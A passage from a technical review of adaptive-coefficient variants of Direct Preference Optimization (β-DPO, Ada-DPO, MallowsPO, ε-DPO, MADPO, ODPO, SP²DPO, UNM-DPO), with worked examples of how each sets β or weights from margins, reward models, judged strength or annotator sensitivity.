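−τ log σ(z/τ) + (ρ₀ − log 2)τ.

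Training minimises this objective over both the rewards and τ. Each pair has its own τ, with an upper limit of τ_max. Each time a pair appears in training, a few steps of Newton's method find its τ.

The DPO version, Ada-DPO, replaces z with h. Its first term is the DPO loss with β set to 1/τ, multiplied by τ. A large τ therefore acts like a small β, except that the gradient with respect to h starts at magnitude ½ for every τ.

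We can also solve for τ directly by setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero, which shows that |h|/τ must equal a constant that depends only on ρ₀. For ρ₀ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues chose for summarisation, the constant is about 0.94, so τ is about 1.06 times |h|, kept between 0.1 and 4. The Newton steps add no information about the annotators, because τ is just the size of the model's current margin multiplied by a constant.

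With many labels per pair, this rule comes close to switching τ between two values. Hong and colleagues prove that the best τ is at its lower limit when people are divided and at its upper limit when they mostly agree. With ρ₀ = 0.1, the switch happens when 72% choose the same response. The final margin is τ · logit(p), where p is now the share choosing that response, so a few extra votes could raise it from about 0.09 just below 72% to about 3.8 just above.

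The method did well on simulated robots, where the researchers generated the preference labels from a known reward. On a hopping robot, its best return was 1,692, compared with 1,325 for the standard loss. The advantage was larger on all three robots when the researchers selected reward models by accuracy on held-out comparisons rather than by the robot's return. The gains on language were less certain. With Llama-2 7B on HH, a variant with a quadratic penalty on τ beat the starting model on 56.0% of prompts, compared with 53.4% for DPO, but with 800 test prompts this difference could be due to chance.

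Hong and colleagues also compared τ with annotators' confidence scores in the summarisation data. Training never used these scores, but τ was higher on average where annotators were more confident. The model's margins therefore contain some information about how strongly people prefer a response, though a correlation doesn't show how the coefficient should depend on preference strength.

### MallowsPO

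In *MallowsPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) base the coefficient on how much people are likely to disagree about a prompt. They expect more agreement on "1 + 1 = ?" than on the best US city to live in. They start from Mallows's 1957 model of rankings, which assumes a central ranking of the possible responses and makes the probability of any ranking proportional to φ^d, where d is its distance from the central one. Nearly everyone gives the central ranking when φ is near 0, and all rankings are equally likely when φ is 1.

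One version of MallowsPO measures distance by squared differences in rank and assumes that people choose between two responses with probability

σ(c(x) · rank gap), where c(x) = −2 log φ(x).

This is σ(λΔr) with c(x) as the sensitivity λ and the gap in central rank as the reward gap Δr. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with β replaced by c(x)β, which is the λb rule. The assumption that one step in rank is worth the same on every prompt avoids the problem of unknown scale. Another version of the model measures distance by the number of response pairs in the wrong order and has a different link function.

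φ(x) is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate c(x) from entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token predictions are. They average the entropy of the model before preference training over the tokens of both responses. They then divide by the largest possible entropy, take the negative logarithm and rescale so that the dataset average is 1. On HH the estimates range from about 0.6 to 1.4, with "What is the capital of Kentucky?" towards the upper end and "How do you get over a fear?" towards the lower end.

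The weak point is the assumption that a model's entropy tracks human disagreement. An answer about fear could continue in many ways, but people might still agree that a kind, practical answer is better than a dismissive one. People might also split evenly between two correct answers about Kentucky's capital, even though the model's entropy is low. Chen and colleagues' estimate recovered the true dispersion of rankings simulated from a Mallows model, but that doesn't show that a language model's entropy tracks disagreement between people. The repeated judgments in MultiPref would allow a direct check.

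On Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred this version's responses to DPO's in 57.7% of comparisons with β = 0.1, but in only 50.7% with β = 0.5. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β and the learning rate tuned for both methods, the length-controlled win rates were 43.1% for MallowsPO and 42.6% for DPO, each with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Chen and colleagues list the reason for MallowsPO's advantage as an open question.

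### ε-DPO

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, test how the model's preference for the chosen response would change if β were slightly different. For a small number ε, such as 0.01, they consider two alternatives:

β⁻ = β/(1 + ε) and β⁺ = β/(1 − ε).

Training extra models at β⁻ and β⁺ would take too much compute, so the method approximates those models. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference, so for β⁻ the method moves the trained model's next-token scores away from the reference model's by a fraction ε. For β⁺ it moves them closer by the same fraction. DPO already computes both sets of scores.

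For each preference pair, the method calculates the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one at the current β, a lower value β⁻ and a higher value β⁺. If this difference falls steadily from β⁻ to β⁺, the pair uses β⁻. If it rises steadily, the pair uses β⁺. Otherwise, the pair keeps β. After each training step, the average of the values used in the batch becomes the new shared β.

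For small ε, some calculus turns this into a simpler test. Let K_w be the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, added up over the tokens of the chosen response, and let K_l be the same for the rejected response. Moving the scores away from the reference changes the log-probability difference by about

ε[h − (K_w − K_l)].

ε-DPO lowers β when h is above the threshold K_w − K_l and raises it when h is below. The threshold depends largely on the lengths of the responses and on how far the model has moved from the reference. This rule explains why Lee and colleagues found that pairs with a raised β had smaller margins on average, and why they describe ε-DPO's decisions as the opposite of β-DPO's.

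ε-DPO adjusts β only slightly for individual pairs. With ε = 0.01, the largest coefficient in a batch is only 2% above the smallest. The shared β can change much more over many steps. If 60% of pairs lower it and 40% raise it at every step, it falls by more than half in 400 steps. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as a schedule that changes β for all pairs during training. Lee and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew faster with a larger ε, which is consistent with a falling β. A training run that used the batch average for every pair would show whether the differences between pairs matter.

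The gains that Lee and colleagues report over DPO are large. Their method's length-controlled win rate was 46.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and 35.6% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 26.8%. They tuned ε and the learning rate for their method but took the DPO results from the SimPO paper.

### Margin Adaptive DPO

Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) doesn't use the margins of the model in training. Rho first fits a separate reward model to the same comparisons and calculates g, the reward it gives the chosen response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. The loss is the DPO loss times a weight w:

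−w log σ(βh), where w = σ(cg)/σ(g).

The factor c depends on the size of the gap g. It is close to a maximum, such as 4, when the gap is small, equals 1 at a threshold t, and falls towards a minimum between 0 and 1 for larger gaps. If g is below −t, the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, and w is set to 1 to keep it from growing too large.

Suppose many annotators judged a pair whose gap is below the threshold, and the reward model predicts their choices correctly. The weights then change the more popular response's share of the training weight from σ(g) to σ(cg), so DPO fits βh = cg instead of βh = g. If g = 2 and c = 4, a pair on which 88% of people agree has the same effect as one on which 99.97% agree. Labels for the more popular response get a weight of about 1.1 and labels for the other get about 0.003, so the method amplifies a subtle preference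 mostly by almost removing the labels of people who disagree with it.

Rho states the result βh = cg for all pairs, but the proof covers only those below the threshold. Above it, labels that contradict the reward model keep a weight of 1, and the fitted margin satisfies

βh = log(σ(cg)/σ(−g)).

Even when c is 0, this is at most log 2, or about 0.69, below g. For a gap of 8 the target is 7.3, whereas the stated result would make it 0. The damping of easy pairs is therefore much weaker than it appears, which fits what Rho found when testing the two parts separately. Each model's score here is the share of wins minus the share of losses against the untrained model:

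| Training method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45% |
| Damping only | 48 to 52% |
| Amplification only | 80 to 83% |

These results come from Qwen2.5-7B summarizing Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. In direct comparisons, MADPO's net win rate was 31 to 35% against DPO and 2 to 11% against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Rho cautions that the experiments cover one model family and one task.

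### A clear pair and an ambiguous pair

To compare the rules, take the question about South Africa's president as a clear pair and the one about screening job applicants as an ambiguous pair. Suppose that partway through training, h is 20 on the clear pair and 2 on the ambiguous one. The base β is 0.1, so M is 2 and 0.2. The remaining inputs are:

- for β-DPO, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1;
- for Ada-DPO, the summarisation settings above;
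- for MallowsPO, c(x) = 1.3 on the clear pair and 0.7 on the ambiguous one;
- for ε-DPO, ε = 0.01 and K_w − K_l = 5 on both pairs;
- for MADPO, g = 8 and 0.5, a threshold of 7, and c = 0 above the threshold and 4 below it.

| Rule | Clear pair | Ambiguous pair | Larger coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO, per-pair version | 0.16 | 0.052 | Clear |
| β-DPO, both pairs in one batch | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | Neither |
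| Ada-DPO (1/τ) | 0.25 | 0.47 | Ambiguous |
| MallowsPO | 0.13 | 0.07 | Clear |
| ε-DPO | 0.099 | 0.101 | Ambiguous |
| MADPO (equivalent β) | 0.11 | 0.025 | Clear |

MADPO leaves β alone, so its row gives the β at which ordinary DPO would fit the same final margin.

Part of the disagreement is about what a larger β does. Wu and colleagues raise β to restrain the model, while Lee and colleagues raise it to strengthen the training signal. But raising β strengthens the push βσ(−βh) only while βh is below about 1.28. The clear pair (βh = 2) is above that point, and the ambiguous pair (βh = 0.2) is below it. The per-pair version of β-DPO raises β for the clear pair and lowers it for the ambiguous one, which roughly halves the push on both. ε-DPO makes the opposite changes, which slightly strengthens both pushes.

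The rules also depend on different signals. At the start of training, h is zero for every pair, so β-DPO, Ada-DPO and ε-DPO treat all pairs alike until the model has learned something. After that, h reflects training progress and response length as well as human preferences. MallowsPO depends on how many ways a response could continue. MADPO's reward model estimates the log-odds of a choice, which combine the reward gap with annotators' sensitivity.

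How the two pairs' coefficients should compare depends on why the clear pair is clear. If annotators were simply more consistent on it, its coefficient should be larger. If its reward gap is larger but sensitivity is the same, the coefficients should be equal. A smaller coefficient on the clear pair can be right when the data combine people with very different sensitivities, because effective sensitivity then falls as the reward gap grows. None of these rules can distinguish between these explanations.

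In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) doubt that likelihoods are a good signal. On HH, they found that the difference in log-probability between the two responses was usually close to zero. They also note that a model gives a high probability to stock phrases such as "That's a great question", whatever the prompt. Their method, RMiPO, corrects for this by subtracting each response's log-probability without the prompt from its log-probability with the prompt. It then adjusts an offset instead of β, making the offset larger when the corrected difference is small or favours the rejected response. The criticism applies less to h because, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, comparing with a reference model removes most of this bias while the two models are still similar.

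### When the model is confident and wrong

Using the model being trained to estimate how decisive human preferences are is circular, because the coefficient affects what the model learns and is then set by the model. In Ada-DPO, this can create a feedback loop. A larger margin gives a larger τ, which makes the gradient shrink more slowly and lets the margin grow further.

The circularity is weaker when training makes only one pass through the data, as in the language experiments on Ada-DPO and ε-DPO. The model hasn't yet trained on a pair when that pair's margin is computed, so the margin comes from what the model learned on other pairs. MADPO lacks this protection because its reward model trains on all the labels before scoring the same pairs.

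A pair's margin can still be badly misleading. Lee and colleagues looked for extreme cases in a model trained with DPO on HH. One prompt asks about the background of the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen reply mostly lists Wikipedia links and the rejected one tries to tell her life story, so the label looks doubtful, but the margin was 88.0. Another prompt asks how to bake baguettes. The chosen reply gives instructions and the rejected one recommends a guide that it doesn't include, yet the margin was −43.2.

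They argue that β-DPO would raise β on the Bessie Smith pair and so strengthen the training signal from a bad label. But the margin on that pair is so large that the signal is almost zero, and a higher β would make it even smaller. The baguette pair is more worrying, because the model strongly prefers the worse response and β-DPO's per-pair rule would lower β where the model needs correcting.

Suppose the same thing happens with the South African question. The annotator correctly chose Ramaphosa, but the model strongly favours Zuma, with h = −20. Ordinary DPO pushes hard on this pair, at 88% of the maximum possible for β = 0.1. With the settings used above and a standard deviation of 1 for M, the other rules do the following:

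| Rule | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|
| β-DPO, per-pair version | β becomes −0.08, so training favours Zuma even more |
| β-DPO with its filter | The filter drops the pair about 97% of the time |
| Ada-DPO | τ reaches its upper limit, as it would for h = +20, and the push is 99% of its maximum |
| MallowsPO | β rises to 0.13 if the model's entropy is low |
| ε-DPO | β rises by 1% |
| MADPO, g = −3 | The weight is about 0.0001, so training ignores the label |
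| MADPO, g = −8 | The weight is 1, as in ordinary DPO |

Taken together, the two MADPO rows are odd because a label counts fully when the reward model strongly disagrees with it but hardly at all when the model disagrees less.

If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, dropping the pair would be best and making a large update on it would be worst. But the margin could be −20 whether the label or the model is wrong, so a rule that limits the effect of wrong labels also limits how much correct labels can fix the model's mistakes.

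Developers can stop a pair's own label from influencing its coefficient by splitting the data in half, fitting a reward model to each half, and using each model to score only the other half. This removes one source of circularity, but it doesn't help with mistakes that are common throughout the data. If most of the annotators still thought that Zuma was president, both reward models would score the wrong answer much higher than the right one.

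## Using recorded or judged preference strength

Annotators can record how strongly they prefer a response, or a second language model can rate the difference between two responses afterwards. Both kinds of label come from outside the model being trained, so that model's confident mistakes don't affect them. Developers still have to decide where to put the label in the DPO loss, which affects how strongly training separates the two responses and the point at which it stops separating them.

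### Weight, offset and scale

For one recorded choice, a strength label can enter the loss as

- a weight w outside the logarithm: −w log σ(βh)
- an offset d inside it: −log σ(βh − d)
- a scale s on the margin: −log σ(sβh)

Suppose many annotators have judged a pair and a fraction p chose the first response. Ordinary DPO fits the pair best when the predicted probability of the first response, σ(βh), equals p, which gives h = logit(p)/β. A weight w multiplies the pair's average loss, so it doesn't change the best-fitting h. An offset d lowers the predicted probability to σ(βh − d), so the best fit becomes h = (logit(p) + d)/β. A scale s changes the predicted probability to σ(sβh), so the best fit becomes h = logit(p)/(sβ).

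The table compares the three for a label of 2, with β = 0.1 and p = 0.75. The push is how strongly one recorded choice of the first response raises h.

| Where the label enters | Push at h = 0 | Push at h = 20 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (DPO) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 11 |
| Weight of 2 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 11 |
| Offset of 2 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 31 |
| Scale of 2 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 5.5 |

At the first step, DPO, the offset and the scale are hard to tell apart. By h = 20, the offset gives about four times DPO's push, and the scale gives less than a third of DPO's push. Doubling the scale also halves the final margin. With enough labels and training, a developer who raises β on strongly preferred pairs will therefore get smaller margins on them.

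Weighting leaves the final margin unchanged only if the weight is the same for both sides. Suppose the 75% who chose the first response called it "slightly better" (weight 1) and the other 25% called theirs "much better" (weight 3). The two sides then have equal total weight, and the final margin is 0 instead of 11. With a weighted loss, a minority with strong preferences can therefore balance a majority with weak ones, which can't happen in ordinary DPO. Offsets also counteract each other if each one favours the response its annotator chose. With an offset of 2 on every label, the final margin is 27, instead of the 31 it would be if every offset favoured the first response, and an even split gives 0.

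Even equal weights matter when the model can't fit every pair, because they determine which pairs it fits best. They also matter when each pair has a single label, because the margin h then has no final value and grows faster with a larger weight.

Where a preference-strength label should enter the DPO loss depends on what it measures. A label for sensitivity λ belongs in the scale, because a coefficient of λb gives the intended KL penalty b. A label for the size of the reward gap can go in an offset, which raises the target margin. A label for how much harm a mistake on the pair would do makes more sense as a weight on that pair's loss.

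### Why a fixed weight can't replace a scale

He and colleagues prove that giving each pair its own β is different from giving each pair its own fixed weight. With coefficient β_i, the push on a pair is β_i σ(−β_i h). With weight w and a shared β, it is wβσ(−βh). The two are equal only if

w = β_i σ(−β_i h) / (βσ(−βh)).

Unless β_i = β, the right-hand side changes with h, so no fixed weight can satisfy the equation for every h. For example, if β_i = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the weight would have to be 2.2 at h = −20, 2 at h = 0 and 0.3 at h = 20.

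The argument requires the margin of a single pair to take three different values during training, whereas their proposition assumes that three different pairs have three different nonzero margins. As h increases, the required weight rises to a peak and then falls, so at most two values of h can give the same weight. Three values are a mild requirement because training keeps changing h. The difference between a weight and a scale is quicker to see in the table's final margins, where a weight of 2 leaves the margin at 11 and a scale of 2 halves it.

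The proof covers only fixed weights. A developer who recalculated w from the formula at every step would reproduce the per-pair β exactly.

### Offsets in Llama 2 and ODPO

Meta used an offset to train the reward model for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Annotators chose one of four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the loss subtracted a margin m that depended on the answer:

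−log σ(r_w − r_l − m),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) apply the same idea to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO). They justify it with the random utility model, in which the probability that an annotator perceives the first response as better by more than d is σ(Δr − d) if the noise difference is logistic. Minimising the ODPO loss therefore maximises the probability that the chosen response is perceived as better by at least the offset.

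This isn't quite the probability of what an annotator reported. Suppose people say "slightly better" when the perceived difference is between 0 and 1, and "much better" above that. The probability of a "slightly better" label is

σ(Δr) − σ(Δr − 1),

which is highest at Δr = 0.5. A loss built on this probability would pull h back down once it passed 5, for β = 0.1. ODPO would give the label a small offset and keep raising h, so it never treats "slightly better" as evidence that the gap is small. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own offsets, which they describe as surrogates for a full model of the strength categories.

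In its main experiments, ODPO sets the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores, so the offset is negative when the difference is below 1. Amini and colleagues tested this by training GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the scores. Under their scoring rule, two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is always negative. Two reviews with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2 points, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.69. At the start of training, a pair's gradient is 18% as large as under DPO if the scores differ by 0.1, and 131% as large if they differ by 1.9. ODPO therefore changes training mostly by reducing the effect of near-ties.

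The sentiment experiment compared the methods by plotting average sentiment against KL divergence for 14 values of β, with two sets of samples for each. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all the best trade-offs came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. Taking the logarithm of the score difference seems to help, since models that used it reached a positive-sentiment probability of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those that used the raw difference needed a divergence of about 1. Multiplying the offset by a larger constant tended to raise both sentiment and divergence, although it raises the target margin only for pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 and lowers it for pairs that differ by less.

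In a second test, GPT-Neo-2.7B was trained to produce less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half while DPO barely changed it, but with 10,000 pairs DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. In both tests the offsets came from an automatic classifier, so the strength labels had none of the inconsistency of human reports.

The summarisation test is closer to ordinary preference data. Human raters had scored summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors above 50%. These results are weak evidence that offsets based on human ratings help.

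### The weighted loss in HelpSteer2

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compare an ordinary loss, a Llama 2-style offset and a new loss called Scaled Bradley–Terry. The new loss weights each pair by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", as if the pair appeared that many times in the dataset. They argue that, unlike the offset, it doesn't assume the rewards must differ by at least a set amount.

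Annotators had to pick a side unless neither response was valid. Before filtering, the weighted kappa for direction and strength together was only 0.489. As in HelpSteer3, the researchers applied a 2-point limit to the three closest votes. They then rounded the average vote to the nearest whole number and dropped pairs that rounded to 0.

Split votes pass the 2-point limit only if all three votes are "slightly better". Their average is then a third of a point from zero, so the rounding removes those pairs. Every remaining pair therefore has a unanimous label, and a larger weight changes how fast its margin grows but not where it ends.

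The table shows each loss's results with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The other columns are for models trained with the DPO version of each loss.

| Loss | RewardBench | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Offset | 91.5% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 41.0% | 52.9% |

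The weighted loss also did best when training started from a reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings, scoring 93.7% against 93.0% for the loss with an offset and 92.7% for the ordinary loss, so the weight seems to help reward models a little. For DPO, the three losses differ in length-controlled win rate by far less than the standard errors of about 1.7 points, though Wang and colleagues call the weighted version the best and take this as a sign that modelling preference strength matters. All three DPO versions also scored below the starting model's 55.7% on Arena-Hard.

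The coefficients may explain why the offset made so little difference. The reported KL penalty is 0.01 for ordinary DPO and 0.001 for the other two versions. If this penalty is β, an offset of 1 equals an extra 1,000 in h. Until h reaches the hundreds, the push stays close to βσ(d), which is 0.73β, 0.88β and 0.95β for the three strengths. The offset then works like a mild weight, with "much better" pairs counting only 1.3 times as much as "slightly better" ones, compared with three times as much under the explicit weight.

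### SP²DPO: a β from two ratings

Most preference datasets have no strength labels. SP²DPO (Semantic Per-Pair DPO), by He and colleagues, uses language models to supply them before training begins. Three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) judged 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI scores. For each pair, a judge names the main kind of difference, such as safety, factuality or style, then rates the size of the difference and its own confidence from 0 to 1. Under the rating instructions, judges must not count length as a virtue and must give low confidence when the preference is debatable.

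The size and confidence are multiplied to give an effective gap g, and the pair's coefficient is

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27g.

For a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, g is 0.72 and β_i is about 0.22. The range from 0.03 to 0.3 includes the common default of 0.1. The formula doesn't use the kind of difference, although it may influence how judges rate the size.

Each judge rates every pair under three differently worded sets of instructions, so the dataset needs about 540,000 ratings. For each judge, the method takes the median of g over the three wordings and converts it to a β. It then averages the β values over the judges. The median limits the effect of a single odd answer. If the three values of g are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, their mean is 0.34 but their median is 0.06. However, the instructions don't all define size the same way. One set defines it as how far apart the responses are, and another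 as how much "learning signal" the preference provides.

Suppose judges give the pair about South Africa's president the ratings above, and give the job-screening pair 0.3 for both size and confidence. Suppose also that 95% of people agree on the first pair and 55% on the second.

| Pair | β_i | First push | Final margin | Final margin with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's president | 0.22 | 0.11 | 13 | 29 |
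| Job screening | 0.054 | 0.027 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

He and colleagues want important, reliable pairs to have more influence, and these pairs do have more at the first training step. With repeated labels, though, the final margin on the clear pair is less than half of what ordinary DPO would give, while the margin on the disputed pair is nearly double. UltraFeedback has one label per pair, so training never reaches these final margins, but the advantage of the larger β still fades as margins grow. If both margins rise together, the job-screening pair gets the stronger push once they pass about 10.

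In their tests, SP²DPO performed about as well as DPO with a tuned β. Because the coefficients are part of the dataset, anyone can inspect them before training. He and colleagues warn that averaging over judges reduces random variation but can't remove a bias the judges share.

### A learned scale with recorded strengths

Khorasani and colleagues combine offsets with a learned scale in uncertainty-normalized margin DPO (UNM-DPO). Each prompt gets a number q, meant to play the part of the noise scale, and each comparison gets an offset d equal to its recorded strength of 1, 2 or 3. The loss is −log σ of one of two scores:

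- advantage-only: βh/q − d
- whole-residual: (βh − d)/q

In both versions, the coefficient on h is β/q. If q were the true noise scale, this would be the correction that a shared β lacks, because the coefficient would fall where annotators are noisier. The versions differ in the margin at which the score becomes positive. For β = 0.05 and a strength of 2:

| q | Coefficient on h | Threshold for h, advantage-only | Threshold for h, whole-residual |
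|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 80 | 40 |

The whole-residual version fits annotators who say "better" when the perceived difference in quality exceeds a fixed amount, while the advantage-only version fits those whose threshold is fixed relative to the noise. On a confusing prompt, the second group needs a larger difference before using the stronger label. The random utility model is consistent with both kinds of annotator.

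An early attempt trained q and the language model together. The fitted values of q clustered near their upper limit of 2, with a mean of 1.99. Most scores were negative. Dividing a negative score by a larger q brings it closer to zero, which lowers the loss regardless of the noise on that prompt.

The final method fits q first, in three stages. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups with q fixed at 1. Each auxiliary model then computes βh for the group left out of its training, so a pair's own label can't influence its margin. Finally, a small neural network learns to predict q from a summary of the prompt by reducing the whole-residual loss with the auxiliary margins held fixed. Its outputs stay between 0.5 and 2, their geometric mean over the training prompts is exactly 1, and a penalty discourages values far from 1. The network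 does not receive the responses or the strength labels as inputs. Developers then freeze q and train the final language model.

It is less clear what q measures. Call βh − d the residual of a comparison. A positive residual favours a smaller q and a negative one favours a larger q. If an auxiliary model gives βh = 1 on two comparisons, one labelled "slightly better" and the other "much better", the residuals are 0 and −2. Other things being equal, prompts with *stronger* recorded preferences therefore get a larger q and look noisier. This would be odd if q measured human noise, but it makes sense if q measures how far the auxiliary models fall short of their offsets.

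Even identical prompts can end up with different scales. Khorasani and colleagues consider two prompts that both have a residual of 0.55 and show that a scale of 1 for each is not a local minimum. Setting one scale to 2 and the other to 0.5 lowers the loss, including the penalty, from 0.455 to 0.431. A spread in the fitted values of q is therefore weak evidence that noise varies between prompts.

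They also trained a network to predict disagreement directly, measured by how spread out the annotators' votes were for each HelpSteer3 pair. On prompts not used in training, the correlation between predicted and actual spread was only 0.015, or 0.027 when the network was also given the responses. This may be partly because HelpSteer3's filter had already removed much of the disagreement.

### How response length can look like noise

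A log-ratio margin is a sum over tokens, so longer responses tend to have larger margins. Khorasani and colleagues prove that this length effect alone can make two prompts appear to differ in scale.

Suppose every comparison has an offset of 2 and responses average 200 tokens. On the first prompt, both responses in a pair have 100 tokens or both have 300, with equal probability. On the second, both have 150 or both have 250. The auxiliary models do equally well per token on every pair, so βh would be 2 for a pair of 200-token responses. βh is then 1 or 3 on the first prompt and 1.5 or 2.5 on the second, which gives residuals of ±1 and ±0.5.

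For a residual e, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−e/q)) = log 2 + log cosh(e/(2q)) − e/(2q),

where the e raised to a power is the usual constant. The residuals average zero on both prompts, so the last term cancels. The middle term grows with the size of e/q, and a larger q reduces it. Since the geometric mean of the two scales must be 1, raising one lowers the other. Starting from 1 and 1, raising q on the first prompt saves more than it costs on the second, because the first prompt's residuals are larger. With the penalty used in the experiments, the best values are about 1.4 and 0.7.

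The second prompt's coefficient β/q is therefore almost twice the first's, although the prompts differ only in the spread of their response lengths. The construction relies on margins that would match the offset exactly at the average length. It proves that the distortion can occur, but doesn't measure its size in real data.

Their remedy, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, then applies the whole-residual loss. In the example, every residual becomes zero and the penalty sets both scales to 1. Dividing by length makes the margins much smaller, so the coefficient has to be larger. On HelpSteer3 it is 0.05 times the median length of 364.5 tokens, or about 18.2. This version did best in most of their comparisons.

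However, dividing by length makes the coefficient on the total margin h depend on how long the responses are. Before dividing by q, the coefficient is 0.18 if both responses have 100 tokens and 0.018 if both have 1,000. This tenfold difference is larger than the fourfold range allowed for q and, like the distortion it replaces, is unrelated to annotators' sensitivity.

### Does a rating of importance measure sensitivity?

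Recorded strength seems to follow the reward gap more than the annotator's consistency. In HelpSteer2, annotators first rated each response for helpfulness and then compared the two. The difference in ratings correlated at 0.90 with the reported preference, and in 93% of strong preferences the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale. The correlation is probably inflated because the same people gave both answers within minutes. Neither answer measures how often they would make the same choice again.

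Ratings by a language model have the same problem. In the earlier example, annotators agreed 99% of the time on both the spelling correction and the correction to dangerous medical advice. The spelling pair therefore needs the larger β, because it has a small reward gap and high sensitivity. But a judge using SP²DPO's instructions might be certain about both pairs and rate the size of the difference as 0.1 for spelling and 0.95 for medicine, which would give spelling the smaller β, 0.057 compared with 0.29. With enough labels, SP²DPO would fit a margin of 81 for the spelling pair and 16 for the medical pair, while ordinary DPO would fit 46 for both.

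The confidence rating mixes several things, though it looks closer to what's needed. Judges are told to lower it when a preference is debatable, so the job-screening pair would get a low rating even if every annotator had a firm view. At best, it predicts how much a population agrees, which depends on the reward gap and differences in taste as well as sensitivity. Judges also see which response is labeled as preferred before they rate the pair, which may make them too ready to accept the label. A confidence of 0.9 that the label is right would fit more naturally into cDPO, as an error rate of 0.1.

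Multiplying the ratings makes them harder to interpret. A size of 0.9 with a confidence of 0.4 and a size of 0.4 with a confidence of 0.9 both give β = 0.13. If size stood for Δr and confidence for λ, their product would be λΔr, which can already be inferred from the choices, but the coefficient should contain only λ.

Repeated human judgments could test the confidence rating by itself. Researchers would ask people to judge the same pairs on two occasions and check whether their judgments were more consistent on high-confidence pairs than on lower-confidence pairs of the same rated size. He et al. leave comparing their ratings with human judgments to future work.

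## Estimating a sensitivity for each annotator

If a dataset records who made each comparison, developers can estimate how consistently each person chooses and give that person's labels their own coefficient. This does not require strength ratings, and the estimate uses all of that person's comparisons.

Suppose all annotators share the same rewards and annotator j has sensitivity λ_j. Then j picks the first response with probability σ(λ_jΔr), and the DPO loss on one of j's choices is

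−log σ(λ_jβh).

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, ordinary DPO fits a margin of 20 to the choices of the careful annotator (λ = 2) and 5 to those of the hurried one (λ = 0.5). With the right λ_j in the loss, DPO fits the intended margin of 10 to both annotators' choices.

Choices still reveal only the ratios between sensitivities, so researchers need a convention, such as setting the average of log λ_j to zero. In the DPO loss, doubling every λ_j is the same as doubling β, so tuning β compensates for the choice of convention. The reliability of the ratios also depends on how much overlap there is in the pairs annotators judge. If one person judges only medical questions and another only jokes, a higher λ for the first could just reflect larger reward gaps in the medical pairs.

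One label gives very little information about λ_j, but information accumulates over many labels from the same person. For someone with λ near 1 who judges pairs with known gaps of 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.3/√n after n labels, which is 0.50 after 20 and 0.16 after 200. The real errors are larger because the rewards have to be estimated too.

### From types of feedback to individual people

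Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the same kind of choice model beyond comparisons, treating demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as noisy choices between options. When they combine several signals, they give each its own rationality coefficient. Liu, Shi and Sun list this paper among those that model annotators' reliability, but it assigns coefficients to pieces of feedback rather than to the people who give them.

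*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate λ for each teacher, which the algorithm is given in advance. For each new pair, the algorithm calculates which teacher's answer would most reduce the expected error in the reward model, asks that teacher, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The best teacher to ask is often one of the less rational ones, because someone who never makes a mistake reveals which response is better but not by how much, whereas occasional mistakes suggest that the gap is small.

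We can quantify this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely labels let us estimate an unknown quantity. For a reward gap of 1, the careful annotator's label carries about seven times as much information about the size of the gap as the hurried annotator's. For a gap of 4, the hurried annotator's label carries about 20 times as much as the careful one's, because the careful annotator almost never errs. Discarding the noisier annotators can therefore waste useful data if their λ is known. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, extended the problem to teachers who also differ in expertise and in how much they cost to ask.

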